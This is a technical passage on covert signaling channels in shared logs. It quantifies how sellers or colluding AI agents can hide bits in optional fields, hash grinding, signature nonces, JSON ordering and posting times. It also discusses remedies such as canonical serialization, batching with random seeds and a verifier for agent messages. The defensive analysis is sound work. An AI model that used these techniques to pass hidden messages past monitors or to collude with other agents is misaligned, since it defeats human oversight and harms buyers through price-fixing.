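Listing the equally true values takes some knowledge of the trade, such as which of the log's sixteen reason codes fit a storm delay. The inspector should leave false codes out of the count only if someone checks what sellers post, because otherwise a seller willing to lie can use all sixteen.

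### Ten bits in one entry

Suppose seller A is logging the six pallets that arrived a day late. The rules let A post each entry at any second within a ten-second window and include one optional remark, "buyer informed", which is true here. A files its entries in groups of five, and the log shows the entries within each group in the order A chose.

| Field | Who determines it | Possible values | Bits |
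|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Operator | 1 | 0 |
| Time of posting | A | 10 seconds | 3.3 |
| Item | Buyer | 1 | 0 |
| Price, last digit | A | 10 | 3.3 |
| Quantity | Buyer | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery outcome | The storm | 1 | 0 |
| Reason code | A | 2 | 1 |
| Optional remark | A | 2 (present or absent) | 1 |
| Order within the group | A | 120 for five entries | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 10.0 |

Five entries can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, which gives 6.9 bits for the group, or 1.4 per entry. With about 10 bits in each entry, A needs two entries to send a 13-bit price proposal. An entry for an on-time delivery carries about 9 bits because it needs no reason code.

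The inspector counts the prices that A would have been about equally willing to charge. Changing the last digit of the price per pallet changes the bill for six pallets by at most 54 cents.

### Hashes and signatures

The table leaves out the document hash and the signature because they can hold far more than all the other fields together. A typical hash is 256 bits long, which is enough for nineteen price proposals. A can put any 256 bits in the field unless someone opens the delivery note and recomputes its hash, in which case only the correct value will pass. The inspector can't detect an encrypted message by looking at the field, because encrypted messages and genuine hashes both look like random characters.

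Checking the hash lowers this number but may not bring it to zero. A writes the delivery note itself and can word it in many accurate ways, each with a different hash, so it can keep redrafting the note until the hash begins with the bits it wants. Fixing *k* bits takes about 2ᵏ drafts on average. For 13 bits that is about 8,000 drafts, which a computer can produce in a fraction of a second, while 40 bits would take about a trillion. If the buyer wrote the note, A has no choice over the hash.

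Signatures have the same weakness if they include a random number, as Simmons showed. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Ethereum accounts commonly use, that number has nearly 256 bits. A rival that knows A's secret signing key can recover the whole number, but it could also forge A's entries, so A has good reason not to share the key. Without sharing it, A can still try random numbers until part of the signature contains the bits it wants, though each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries. Computing the number from the message instead helps only if someone can verify that A did so.

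### Why the count is an upper limit

A count of possible values assumes that the seller can use all of them equally often. Shannon's entropy is a measure that also covers unequal choices. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which value of X will occur, where p(x) is the probability of the value x:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For *n* equally likely values, the entropy is log₂ *n*, and unequal probabilities give less. Suppose that honest sellers record nine in ten storm delays as "weather", although "carrier delay" would be just as true. If A keeps to the same proportions to avoid standing out, its reason code carries 0.47 bits instead of 1.

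A choice also carries less information when one option is inconvenient for the seller. If the remark usually prompts a phone call from the buyer, A may want to include it in only one entry out of twenty. The choice of whether to include it then carries an average of 0.29 bits per entry.

Errors between the writer and the reader reduce the amount further. Mutual information measures how much B learns about A's message from what it reads in the log:

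I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is A's message, Y is what B reads, and H(X|Y) is B's remaining uncertainty about X after reading Y. Suppose A's two messages are equally likely and a clerk who retypes the reason codes gets one in ten wrong. B starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.47 bits left after reading the code, so it has learned 0.53 bits.

The capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information that A can reach by changing how often it uses each value:

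C = max I(X; Y), over all choices of p(x)

H(X) is at most log₂ *n*, and H(X|Y) is never negative, so the capacity is at most log₂ *n*, the figure in the inspector's count.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies these measures to messages between AI agents. It defines leakage as the mutual information between the colluders' hidden state and their messages, given everything they are allowed to tell each other. By this definition, the choice of code is leakage, but the news that the paper was delivered a day late is not. The choice carries at least log₂ M bits if M valid alternatives remain open and the colluders can use them equally often with almost no reading errors. Sellers that do not care about attention or cost can therefore get the full count out of an error-free log. A designer should plan for the full count, since a seller's caution may not last.

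Measured leakage can be too low or too high. In Tailor's strictest tests, programs that tried to recover the hidden state did no better than guessing, but he treats this as evidence rather than proof, because a stronger program might succeed. An estimate from a short log can be too high because a few dozen entries will show some match between codes and later prices by chance. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, measures leftover capacity as mutual information and applies a standard correction for small samples.

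### Adding up fields

The inspector can add the bits from separate fields only if the seller can make each choice independently of the others. If the log sorted each group of entries by time, for example, the seconds would determine the order (apart from ties), and the inspector could no longer add the 1.4 bits for order.

When fields depend on one another, the safe method is to count valid entries as a whole. Suppose the rules require the remark with code 7 and leave it optional with code 4. A can write code 7 with the remark, code 4 with it, or code 4 without it. These three possibilities carry 1.6 bits, not the 2 bits we would get by counting each field separately.

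Adding too much makes the estimate too high, which at least errs on the safe side. Changing one field at a time can make it too low. Suppose the rules require the remark with code 7 and forbid it with code 4. An inspector who changes only the code or only the remark gets an invalid entry, so neither field seems to leave a choice. But A can still choose between two valid entries and send 1 bit.

ERC-8004 ratings have this property, since a reviewer can write the same rating differently only by changing both the whole number and the number of decimal places.

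### Adding up entries

If A posts 40 deliveries a day, two of them late, its daily entries carry about 363 bits, enough for 27 price proposals. Even if the operator removes nearly all the free choices and leaves only 0.05 bits per entry, A can send 2 bits a day and finish a proposal within a week.

Colluding sellers will also react to one another's entries. Tailor shows that, even with these reactions, *T* entries can reveal at most *T* × *b* bits if each new entry can reveal at most *b* bits given everything posted before it.

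Metere turns this sum into a running budget for each destination. His monitor estimates how many hidden bits each outgoing message could carry and subtracts them from the budget, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. In a shared log every entry goes to all readers, so the operator would need a budget for each author instead.

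### ERC-8004, field by field

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the fields that the registry publishes with each feedback entry. The table counts the choices open to a satisfied customer who wants to post a rating of 90 on Ethereum within the next hour.

| Field | Who determines it | Free choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agent | Reviewer | None for a genuine review; otherwise any of about 32,000 agents | 0 to 15 |
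| Reviewer's address | Reviewer, by choosing a wallet | One of 16, if the reviewer has that many | 4 |
| Feedback number | Registry | None | 0 |
| Value and decimal places | Reviewer | 19 ways to write 90 | 4.2 |
| Two tags | Reviewer | Any text, or none | No fixed limit |
| Endpoint (the service's address) | Reviewer | Any text, or none | No fixed limit |
| Link to a longer report | Reviewer | Any text, or none | No fixed limit |
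| Hash of that report | Reviewer | Any 256 bits, if nobody checks | 256 |
| Time | Reviewer, roughly | One of about 300 blocks | 8.2 |

A reviewer that uses one wallet and leaves every optional field blank still has about 12.5 bits of free choice, almost enough to encode a price proposal. It can send slightly less than that because it cannot be certain which block will include its entry. The fee is hardly a deterrent. Xiong and colleagues found a median cost of 5.5 cents per feedback entry on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, another blockchain they studied.

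The value can carry much more when it reports a measurement. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* repeats the specification's example of a 560-millisecond response time, written as 560 with no decimal places. But the registry would also accept 560 followed by eighteen decimal places. Nobody else can check digits that far beyond the precision of an ordinary clock, so an agent could choose all eighteen freely and encode about 60 bits.

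Reviewers can also choose the scale. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) points out that without a convention, one reviewer may rate from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 100 and a third in stars. Xiong and colleagues found ratings out of 5 and out of 100 under the same tag. This choice can harm the agent being rated, since a 4.5 out of 5 pulls down its average if its other ratings are out of 100.

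Tag length is effectively unlimited here, but a reviewer that wants to look ordinary has far fewer options. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers 980 early feedback entries, in which common tags included "trust", "quality" and "helpfulness". A satisfied customer could truthfully use any of these three, so choosing among them can carry 1.6 bits. Of the 980 entries, 930 had a first tag and 899 had a second. A reviewer that omitted tags at the same rates could send about 0.3 bits by choosing whether to include the first and 0.4 by choosing whether to include the second. However, one address wrote two-thirds of the entries, so these rates partly reflect a single reviewer's habits.

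The link and the hash can carry the most hidden data. The link can contain a whole document instead of pointing to one. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an entry from February 2026 whose link field contains a compressed comment. Quicknode's explorer marks the entry "hash mismatch" but still lists it, with a score of 100. The mismatch may well be an innocent software error, but it shows that a wrong hash does not keep an entry out of the public record. Quicknode also warns that ordinary web links can go dead or lead to changed content, and an inspector may then be unable to check the hash.

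Sellers may not rate themselves in this registry, but they can rate their rivals. Anyone may also attach a response to any feedback entry, so a seller could answer a rival directly underneath a review. In Ethereum's draft specification, a response has its own link and hash.

That draft allowed only one way to write each rating, but it gave the seller another way to signal. Before a customer could leave feedback, the seller had to sign an authorization with an expiry time and a limit on the number of reviews. A seller that could set the expiry to any second of the following day had 86,400 choices, enough to encode about 16.4 bits in an entry that the customer posted.

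### Missing entries, corrections and withdrawals

An inspector who searches only the text of a log will miss most of the choices in the copier-paper example, where the remark accounts for only 1 of the 10 bits. Some data sources also omit fields. The feedback table in Liu's dataset has the raw value, the decimal places and both tags, but not the endpoint, the link or the hash. Ethereum publishes those three fields when a reviewer posts an entry, but Xiong and colleagues note that the registry does not keep them in its stored records. An inspector who queries only those records therefore cannot see fields that a rival can read by following the published events.

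A missing entry can also be a message. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending. If A can rate or skip each of ten suppliers every week, its choice of which ones to rate carries up to 10 bits a week, whatever the ratings are. If the rules require an entry for every delivery, a missing entry breaks them, and the buyer's receipt can reveal it.

Corrections add choices that don't appear in the final version of a log. If A can correct its reason code once, it can post code 4, post code 7, change 4 to 7, or change 7 to 4. These four histories carry 2 bits, but an inspector who reads only the corrected entries will count only 1 bit.

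Revoking a feedback entry singles it out, so a reviewer with a long history can send a message by choosing which entry to revoke. On BNB Smart Chain, the 76 reviewers that Xiong and colleagues counted had written an average of 387 entries each. Choosing one of 387 entries carries 8.6 bits, and the timing of the revocation adds more. Quicknode's explorer lowers the rated agent's reliability score when reviewers often revoke feedback about it, so the penalty may fall on that agent instead of the reviewer. Liu found no revocations among the 980 early entries, so even one would have been conspicuous in that period.

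## Restricting fields and enforcing one canonical form

To close a free choice, a designer has to leave only one valid way to record an event. That single permitted way of writing a fact is its canonical form. Six kinds of rule move a log toward it:

| Rule | Example in the copier-paper log | What seller A can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the field | Drop the optional remark | Nothing |
| Hide it from rivals | Show the reason code only to the buyer | Nothing that rivals can read |
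| Fix a list of values | Accept only sixteen reason codes | Any listed code that is true |
| Add a tie-break rule | Require the lowest-numbered true code | Nothing, if someone can check which codes are true |
| Coarsen numbers | Publish prices in whole dollars | The dollars, but not the cents |
| Reject other forms | Accept 412.6 but not 412.60 | Nothing about the spelling |

Deleting a field is the surest way to stop agents signaling through it, but honest readers lose the field too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signaling price increases through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing future prices they had not committed to charge, but did not fine them.

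Hiding a field from most readers keeps it useful to the rest. If only the buyer can see the reason code for a late delivery, the seller's rivals cannot read a signal in it unless they buy a pallet themselves. But other buyers can no longer use the code to judge the seller.

Restricting a text field to a fixed list reduces the information it can covertly carry but doesn't eliminate it. If ERC-8004 accepted only the tags "trust", "quality" and "helpfulness", the choice among them would still carry 1.6 bits. A tie-break rule would remove that choice, but only if someone can check the facts the rule depends on. If A alone knows why the paper was late, it can post code 7 and deny that the weather contributed. To check this, the operator would also need the carrier's account of the delay.

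Publishing prices in coarser units makes a signal more expensive. If the log published prices in whole dollars instead of cents, an agent that chose the last digit freely could change the bill for six pallets by up to $54 rather than 54 cents.

Restrictions burden honest participants least when they apply to details those participants don't care about. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, give the example of the last three digits of a very large bid.

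### The field rules in the airline judgment

The judgment that ATP and six airlines accepted in March 1994 applied several of these remedies to one database. The Department of Justice explained what each rule was for:

| Rule for the airlines | Choice it removed |
|---|---|
| No first ticket dates | Posting a higher fare before anyone could buy it |
| No tags visible to other airlines | Marking fares on different routes as parts of one deal |
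| No two footnote designators for identical footnotes | Picking among several labels for the same dates |
| No empty footnotes | Adding a label that told the customer nothing |
| No fare codes with meanings beyond the fare's class or terms | Naming a rival by putting its letters in the code |
| No fares intended only to communicate | Posting a higher fare next to an identical cheaper one |

The ban removed first ticket dates without exception, so every fare in the database had to be on sale already. Tags remained, but only ATP and the airline that wrote a tag could see it. The footnote rules imposed a canonical form by requiring exactly one label for each set of contents and prohibiting labels without contents.

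The rule against fares intended only to communicate was harder to apply. An airline could have listed a higher fare, waited for its rivals to match it, and then withdrawn its cheaper fare. No customer would have bought the higher fare while the cheaper one was available. Each entry would have been valid by itself, so an inspector would have had to compare fares and judge the airline's purpose.

The judgment also required ATP to withhold first ticket dates, tags, and duplicate or empty footnotes, so a forbidden entry would not reach rivals even if an airline filed it. ATP could not show airlines a fare change before sending it to the reservation systems that travel agents used, or send airlines updates more often than at least one of those systems loaded them. The Department of Justice wanted to end a private exchange in which airlines could negotiate over fares that the public could not yet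 buy.

### Why sales could still have an end date

Airlines had used last ticket dates to negotiate the end of discounts, but customers could also use them to see when a sale would end. The judgment therefore allowed an airline to post a last ticket date for a new promotional fare if it also advertised the date to consumers. The advertisement had to appear in general media or a mass mailing and reach a meaningful number of likely buyers.

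The Department of Justice expected this condition to keep the dates useful to customers. An airline also had to attach the date at the time it first offered the fare, so it could not propose ending an existing discount by adding a date later.

Airlines could match a rival's sale without advertising. The matching fare had to have the same price, restrictions and last ticket date, and be for the same route or one whose endpoints were within 100 miles of the rival's. An airline could also extend the date once without advertising, to match a rival's extension. It had to keep either the advertisement or a record of the fare it had matched for three years, so inspectors had something outside the database to check.

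A shared log could treat planned prices similarly. The operator might publish the end date of A's discount only after A had sent the same date to its customers. A could still choose the date with its rivals in mind.

### Fares and travel dates after the settlement

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared airline markets that the case was more likely to affect with those it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. Fares also became less closely linked to how often the same airlines met on other routes, where they could punish one another, but this link later recovered. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

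This pattern suggests that the investigation restrained the airlines more than the field rules did. It does not show how the airlines coordinated afterward, or whether fares would have risen more without the rules. The airlines could still raise a fare over a weekend and withdraw the increase if no other airline followed, and they could still use other fields.

One of these was the travel date, which limits when a passenger can fly. The judgment left it in place because customers need it, for example to buy a winter trip to Florida during a summer sale. The Department of Justice warned in 1994 that airlines could not start using travel dates to coordinate fare changes.

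In 2004, the Department of Justice accused American Airlines of doing something similar. According to the department's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American had published a fare that required customers to buy further in advance, but only for travel after a future date. American could therefore show its rivals the stricter terms with little risk of losing passengers. It agreed to pay $3 million. In a statement carried by Breaking Travel News, American called the case a "technical dispute" about a change it had made in 2002, and said it disagreed with the government's reading of the judgment and the facts.

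The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) then barred American Airlines from using the field this way for seven years. American could not use travel dates to start or match a fare increase, or to start or extend a retaliatory fare cut on a route important to a rival. It could still use them for seasons, holidays and special events, and when an airline started or ended service. American admitted nothing, and the order did not bind its rivals.

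The Las Vegas Sun's *Feds eye recent airline ticket price increases* reports that American announced a $10 increase per round trip that would start on June 1, 2003. United matched it the next day, and eight more airlines had followed within four days of the announcement. The Department of Justice was investigating whether such delayed increases violated the judgment. An operator that deletes one field therefore needs to watch whether sellers start using another for the same purpose.

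### The FCC's menu of bids

Starting with Auction 16, the FCC replaced typed bid amounts with a menu, a system known as click-box bidding. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a typical menu of nine bids: the minimum acceptable bid, about 1.1 times that amount, about 1.2 times, and so on. If the minimum was $500,000, a bidder could offer $500,000, $550,000 or $600,000, but not $500,378.

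The menu also prevented expensive typing errors. Several bidders had accidentally added a zero and multiplied their bids by ten.

A choice among nine bids can still carry log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits. Three bids allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, enough to identify any of the 493 markets in the auction where US West and Mercury used code bids. But signaling this way is more expensive, because moving up one step on this menu adds $50,000 to a bid, whereas typing 378 at the end added at most a few hundred dollars.

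In Auction 35, bidders chose from a menu of nine bids, and 98.9% of bids were the minimum. A bidder that bid above the minimum only 1.1% of the time could send at most about 0.12 bits of information per bid.

In some later auctions, the FCC has used a clock format, in which bidders state how many licenses they want at each round's current prices. In the FCC's description of Auction 108, a bid still includes both a quantity and a price. A 2026 FCC proposal for Auction 115 also uses a clock format and has separate rules for which bids are acceptable.

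### Signaling under the later auction rules

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules. A jump bid here is one more than 5% above the minimum.

| Auction and starting year | Permitted bids | Bidders' names during the auction | Bids above the minimum | Jump bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995 | Any amount above the minimum | Public | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35, 2000 | 9 | Public | 1.1% | 1.0% |
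| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Public | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | 3 or fewer | Hidden | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Much of the drop in bids above the minimum was automatic, because the menu had no amounts just above it. The drop in jump bids from 4.3% to about 1% is better evidence that bidders changed their behavior, since they could still make such bids.

The menu did not stop retaliation. In the AWS-1 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had held the high bid since round 55. In round 117, T-Mobile bid for Hawaii again and, for the only time in the auction, bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since round 62. Cavalier took back Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again. T-Mobile did not need to put a market number in its bid, because Cavalier could see who had made it.

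In the 700 MHz auction, the FCC published only the high bid for each license and kept the bidders' names secret until the auction ended. Bajari and Yeo searched this auction and AWS-1 for retaliation, in which a bidder that had lost a license to a rival soon bid on another license that the rival wanted and the bidder apparently did not. By their strictest definition, there were 38 bouts of retaliation in AWS-1 and 17 in the 700 MHz auction, even though the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids.

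However, bidders in the 700 MHz auction could not see whom to punish, so some of those 17 bouts were probably coincidences. The AWS-1 count may include coincidences too. The auctions also differed in their bidders, licenses and minimum opening prices. Bajari and Yeo say their results suggest, but do not prove, that the new rules made collusion harder. They add that bidders may have found less obvious ways to signal.

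Hiding names has drawbacks for honest bidders. The company MetroPCS argued that smaller firms needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders. Marshall and Marx add that secrecy can give a corrupt auctioneer more room to cheat, although automation reduces this risk. They also expect withholding information to do little against large cartels whose members deal with one another repeatedly in many ways. Sellers that interact through a shared log every day are closer to that situation than bidders in a single auction are.

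### One way to write an entry

The data format can give A more choices, which a reader may never see on the screen. Many programs exchange data as JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. JSON programs normally ignore the order of the fields, so A can write the ten fields of a log entry in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The choice of order can carry 21.8 bits, more than enough for a 13-bit price proposal. The earlier count of ten bits applies only if the operator has already fixed the layout.

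A can also vary the text by inserting spaces between fields or by writing 412.6 as 412.60 or 4.126e2. It can replace any of the seven letters in "weather" with a numeric code for the same letter, which gives another 7 bits.

RFC 8785, an internet specification that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in 2020, defines a canonical way to serialize JSON, or turn it into a string of characters. The writer's software takes four steps:

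1. Remove all spaces and line breaks between fields.
2. Sort the fields by name.
3. Write each number in one prescribed form, so 412.60 becomes 412.6.
4. Write each character directly unless JSON requires a code for it.

A then signs the resulting text. The operator can repeat the four steps on whatever A sends and publish only the result, and A's signature will still be valid.

Canonical serialization does not determine what the fields should contain. RFC 8785 accepts all nineteen ways of writing an ERC-8004 rating of 90 because each is a different pair of numbers. The log needs its own rule to remove that choice, such as using the fewest decimal places possible. It also needs rules for optional fields, because a blank remark and a missing one produce different texts, and for accented letters, because RFC 8785 preserves the difference between "é" stored as one character and "é" stored as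 an "e" followed by an accent.

The operator cannot correct such an entry without invalidating A's signature, so it should refuse the entry and ask A to sign a valid version. It should send the refusal privately, because if rivals could see a list of refused entries, A could signal to them by making mistakes on purpose.

### Signatures that leave no choice

Even a canonical entry can have many valid signatures, since an ECDSA signer draws a random number for each one. RFC 6979 (Pornin, 2013) replaces the random number with one calculated from the message and the signer's secret key, so an honest signer always produces the same signature for the same entry.

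Other people cannot easily check that A followed the recipe, because repeating the calculation requires A's secret key. The signature would be valid even if A had chosen the number to carry a message. Ed25519, another popular scheme, has the same weakness even though its standard version is deterministic.

Anyone can also turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one by changing the sign of one of its two numbers. An agent can signal 1 bit by choosing between the two signatures, unless the log accepts only one of them. Ethereum already applies such a rule to transactions.

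A better solution is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each key and message. BLS signatures have this property, as do some forms of RSA if the signer's key is properly generated. Readers who verify a signature then also confirm that it is the only valid one. A still chooses its key, so the operator should register the key in advance and limit how often A can replace it.

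Alternatively, the operator can check A's signature privately and publish the entry under its own signature. The signature that rivals see then contains nothing A chose, but readers have to trust the operator not to forge entries.

### Checking each entry before publication

Tailor's proposal for messages between AI agents combines these remedies in one program, called a verifier. An agent can write anything, but its message is added to the shared record only if the verifier accepts it. The proposal is a preprint by a single author.

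The verifier makes six checks and rejects the message at the first failure:

1. The message refers to the current version of the rules.
2. It uses the correct public random numbers, which no participant controls.
3. It follows from the previous entry in the record.
4. Its content fits a restricted set of permitted meanings.
5. Its fields are in canonical form.
6. A cryptographic proof, or a certificate from trusted hardware, shows that the agent's software produced the message by the prescribed steps.

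When two codes are both true, such as 4 and 7, the public random numbers could be used to pick one, and the verifier could check that A used it. Over many deliveries, buyers would see both causes, whereas a rule that always prefers the lower number would hide the carrier's part in every storm delay. But the proof covers only how A's software handled the facts it received, not whether A supplied all of them.

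#### How much can still leak

Tailor derives an upper bound on the information that colluders can pass through the accepted messages. In slightly simplified notation:

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ Lₜ

- S is what the colluders secretly want to communicate, and T is the record of accepted messages.
- A is the information they may share, and R is the public random numbers.
- Zₜ is the restricted content of message *t*, and Cₜ is everything in A and R plus the earlier messages.
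- Lₜ is an allowance, in bits, for channels that the checks leave partly open, such as timing.

The first sum covers what colluders can communicate by choosing the content. If the event and the public random numbers fully determine that content, the sum is zero and only the allowances remain. The guarantee depends on the designer finding every open channel and setting a large enough allowance for it.

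Field restrictions can't reduce covert capacity below log₂ *M* bits for each choice among *M* equally usable alternatives that pass every check. Stricter formatting doesn't help unless it reduces *M*, and the limit is zero only when *M* is 1. The FCC's nine bids and the two true reason codes are examples of this limit.

#### Measured leakage and delay

In Tailor's strictest tests, which used controlled, synthetic messages, its programs did no better than guessing at the hidden information, and the estimated mutual information was 0.06 bits. In tests with small language models, the programs beat always guessing the most common answer by about 2 percentage points for summaries but 35 for negotiation and planning, where agents had more valid choices.

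He also compared simpler defenses:

| Defense | Advantage in guessing, in percentage points | Usefulness score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 0.705 |
| Recording messages for a later audit | 31.5 | 0.705 |
| Paraphrasing messages | 24.1 | 0.704 |
| Cleaning messages | 18.1 | 0.800 |
| An overseer applying fixed rules | 0 | 0.806 |
| Checking the format only | 0 | 0.900 |

A later audit made no difference because it blocked nothing. Checking the format reduced the measured advantage to zero without cryptographic proofs and had the highest usefulness score. These results support strict formats more clearly than they support the full proposal. Tailor argues that proofs are still necessary against colluders that adapt. In a separate test, programs searched for codes that worked better against the defenses. They gained an advantage of at most 5 percentage points, but the worst-case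 leakage estimate was 2.6 bits, as much as a free choice among six messages carries.

Producing a proof for every message caused a median delay of 27.5 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for a delivery record but would be a problem for agents bargaining in real time. When the software produced a proof for only every sixth message, the median delay for messages without a proof was about a third of a millisecond. The verifier still made its other checks on every message.

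Edits made after the check can reopen a covert channel. Tailor treats any later change, including translation or a human reviewer's correction, as a serious flaw unless the verifier checks the new version. A shared log that lets sellers correct old entries has the same flaw unless the verifier checks the corrected entries.

### The rules applied to the copier-paper log

Suppose the operator adopts a fixed layout, a unique signature scheme and the following rules for seller A's late delivery:

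| Field | New rule | Bits before | Bits after | Honest use that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, last digit | Publish whole dollars | 3.3 | 0 | Comparing prices less than a dollar apart |
| Reason code | List every true code in numerical order | 1 | 0, if the carrier confirms the causes | Quick posting, because A must wait for the carrier |
| Optional remark | Require "buyer informed: yes" or "no" | 1 | 0, if the buyer confirms it | Very little |
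| Time of posting | Unchanged | 3.3 | 3.3 | None |
| Order within the group | Unchanged | 1.4 | 1.4 | None |
| Total | | 10.0 | 4.7 | |

Listing every true reason code is better for buyers than picking one. If the log always recorded storm delays as "weather", a seller that kept using a carrier with no second route would just look unlucky. A complete list also shows that the carrier had no second route, and it leaves A no choice between true codes. If A left one out, the entry would be false, and the carrier's report could reveal the omission.

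The document hash needs a separate rule. The operator could generate a standard delivery note from the other fields and compute the hash from that note, so the hash would add no information. But A could then no longer use the hash to prove that it had photographs of damaged pallets or a letter from the carrier. The operator could keep those documents in a private file for the buyer and inspectors.

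The unique signature scheme may require agents that already use an Ethereum account to manage a second key. Fixed lists also make the log slower to adapt. If deliveries start failing for a reason that has no code, sellers have to use a code that fits poorly until the operator adds the right one. ERC-8004's developers left its fields open because they wanted more flexibility than fixed lists allow.

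The remaining 4.7 bits come from when A posts its entries and how it orders them. At 40 deliveries a day, they add up to about 188 bits, enough for fourteen price proposals. To remove these bits, the operator has to control the timing and order of entries as well as how sellers write them.

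## Batching, delaying and aggregating what is published

An operator can publish entries in batches so that seller A doesn't control their timing or order. It can also hold entries back for weeks or publish only totals. These measures make it harder for a cartel to police its members, but they also slow the warnings that honest buyers rely on.

### Fixed publication windows

The operator can collect entries and publish them together at set times, such as on the hour, leaving out when each was posted. Rivals then cannot see which second A chose, but A may still be able to choose which batch its entry joins. If A has only ten seconds to post for each delivery, it can choose the batch only when those ten seconds span the hour, which happens in about one delivery in 360.

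Few sellers could log a delivery that fast. Suppose instead that A has 24 hours, and that it delivers the paper at 10:20 a.m.

| Publication | Batches A can choose from | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| To the second, without batches | 86,400 | 16.4 |
| Every hour | 25 | 4.6 |
| Every four hours | 7 | 2.8 |
| Once a day, at midnight | 2 | 1 |

The operator can remove the last bit by batching entries by delivery day. Every entry for a Monday delivery could appear at midnight on Tuesday, after the last posting deadline, whether A posted it at once or waited. The buyer's receipt fixes the delivery day, and an entry that misses the deadline breaks a rule. Every reader would have to wait one to two days.

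An entry's size can also vary if it includes a private attachment that rivals can see but not open. Zhao and colleagues propose a gateway for AI agents that pads outgoing content to hide its size and controls how fast it leaves.

### Order within a batch

If the operator lists entries in the order they arrived, the sequence of five entries from A can still carry 6.9 bits. The simplest remedy is to sort them by something A does not choose, such as an order number that the buyer assigned.

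A can manipulate the order even when entries are sorted by a hash of each one, which may look just as neutral because hashes look random. It can redraft its five delivery notes until their hashes fall in the order it wants, which takes about 120 attempts on average. A can also aim for first place without knowing what anyone else will post. After about 1,000 drafts of one note, it can expect a hash in the lowest thousandth of the range, which will come first in a batch of 100 entries about 95% of the time.

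The published order gives rivals new information only when it depends on something A varied that they cannot read. Otherwise, they could work out the order themselves. For example, if the operator keeps delivery notes private but includes them in the hash it sorts by, A can control the published order through the wording of its notes.

A random number drawn after the window closes solves this problem:

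1. The operator closes the window and publishes a hash of the whole batch, which commits it to those entries.
2. A public randomness beacon, a service that issues fresh random numbers on a schedule, publishes its next number, called the seed.
3. The operator attaches the seed to the public text of each entry, hashes the result and sorts by that hash.
4. Readers repeat the calculation to check the order.

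A has to settle its wording before the seed exists, so every order is equally likely whatever A writes. This protection fails if A can withdraw or correct an entry after seeing the seed, or if the operator can try several seeds and keep the one it prefers. The rules should therefore specify in advance which seed will be used, for example the first number the beacon issues after 11:01. This matters most when sellers have a stake in the operator, as the airlines did in ATP.

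When the delivery determines the batch and the seed determines the order, the count for A's late delivery falls from 4.7 bits to zero. A can still choose the price it charges in whole dollars.

### Why random delay leaves a timing channel

An operator might prefer to publish each entry after a random delay instead of waiting for a fixed time. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information can survive such delays. In their model, a sender chooses when to hand packets to a server, which handles them one at a time and takes a random time over each. The receiver sees only when the packets come out. When service times follow an exponential distribution, the capacity is:

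C = μ / e nats per second, or about 0.53 μ bits per second

Here μ is the average number of packets the server can handle per second, and e is about 2.718. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so the sender can convey about half a bit in the average time the server takes to handle one packet. Any other distribution of handling times with the same average lets the sender convey at least as much.

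If A can post whenever it likes, and its entries pass through a queue that takes ten minutes on average to process each one, A can send about 76 bits a day through timing alone, or nearly six price proposals. Watching when its entries appear in the log would not raise A's capacity.

Longer delays slow the channel without closing it. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú showed that a sender can still achieve a positive rate when a server deliberately adds time to disrupt the signal. That rate is inversely proportional to the total average time. If the operator adds an average of twenty minutes to an average delay of ten minutes, A can still send about 25 bits a day.

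*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) gives an early account of the US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which addresses a similar leak between computers. A computer that holds secrets has to acknowledge messages from a less secure one, and could leak a secret by varying how quickly it does so. The Pump stores messages between the two and adds random delay to the acknowledgments.

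*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a scheme for signaling through the pump. If the pump's random delay has an upper limit, the sender can communicate indefinitely at a positive rate. If the delay has no upper limit, the scheme's rate falls to zero and only a finite number of bits get through. This does not hold for every queue, since exponential service times also have no upper limit but still allow half a bit per packet handled. A log whose entries might appear arbitrarily late would also be of little use to buyers.

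Even reducing a channel's capacity to zero may not be enough. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone does not adequately measure the threat. Capacity is the rate a channel can sustain over the long run, but sellers that have agreed on everything except a starting date need to send only a single bit.

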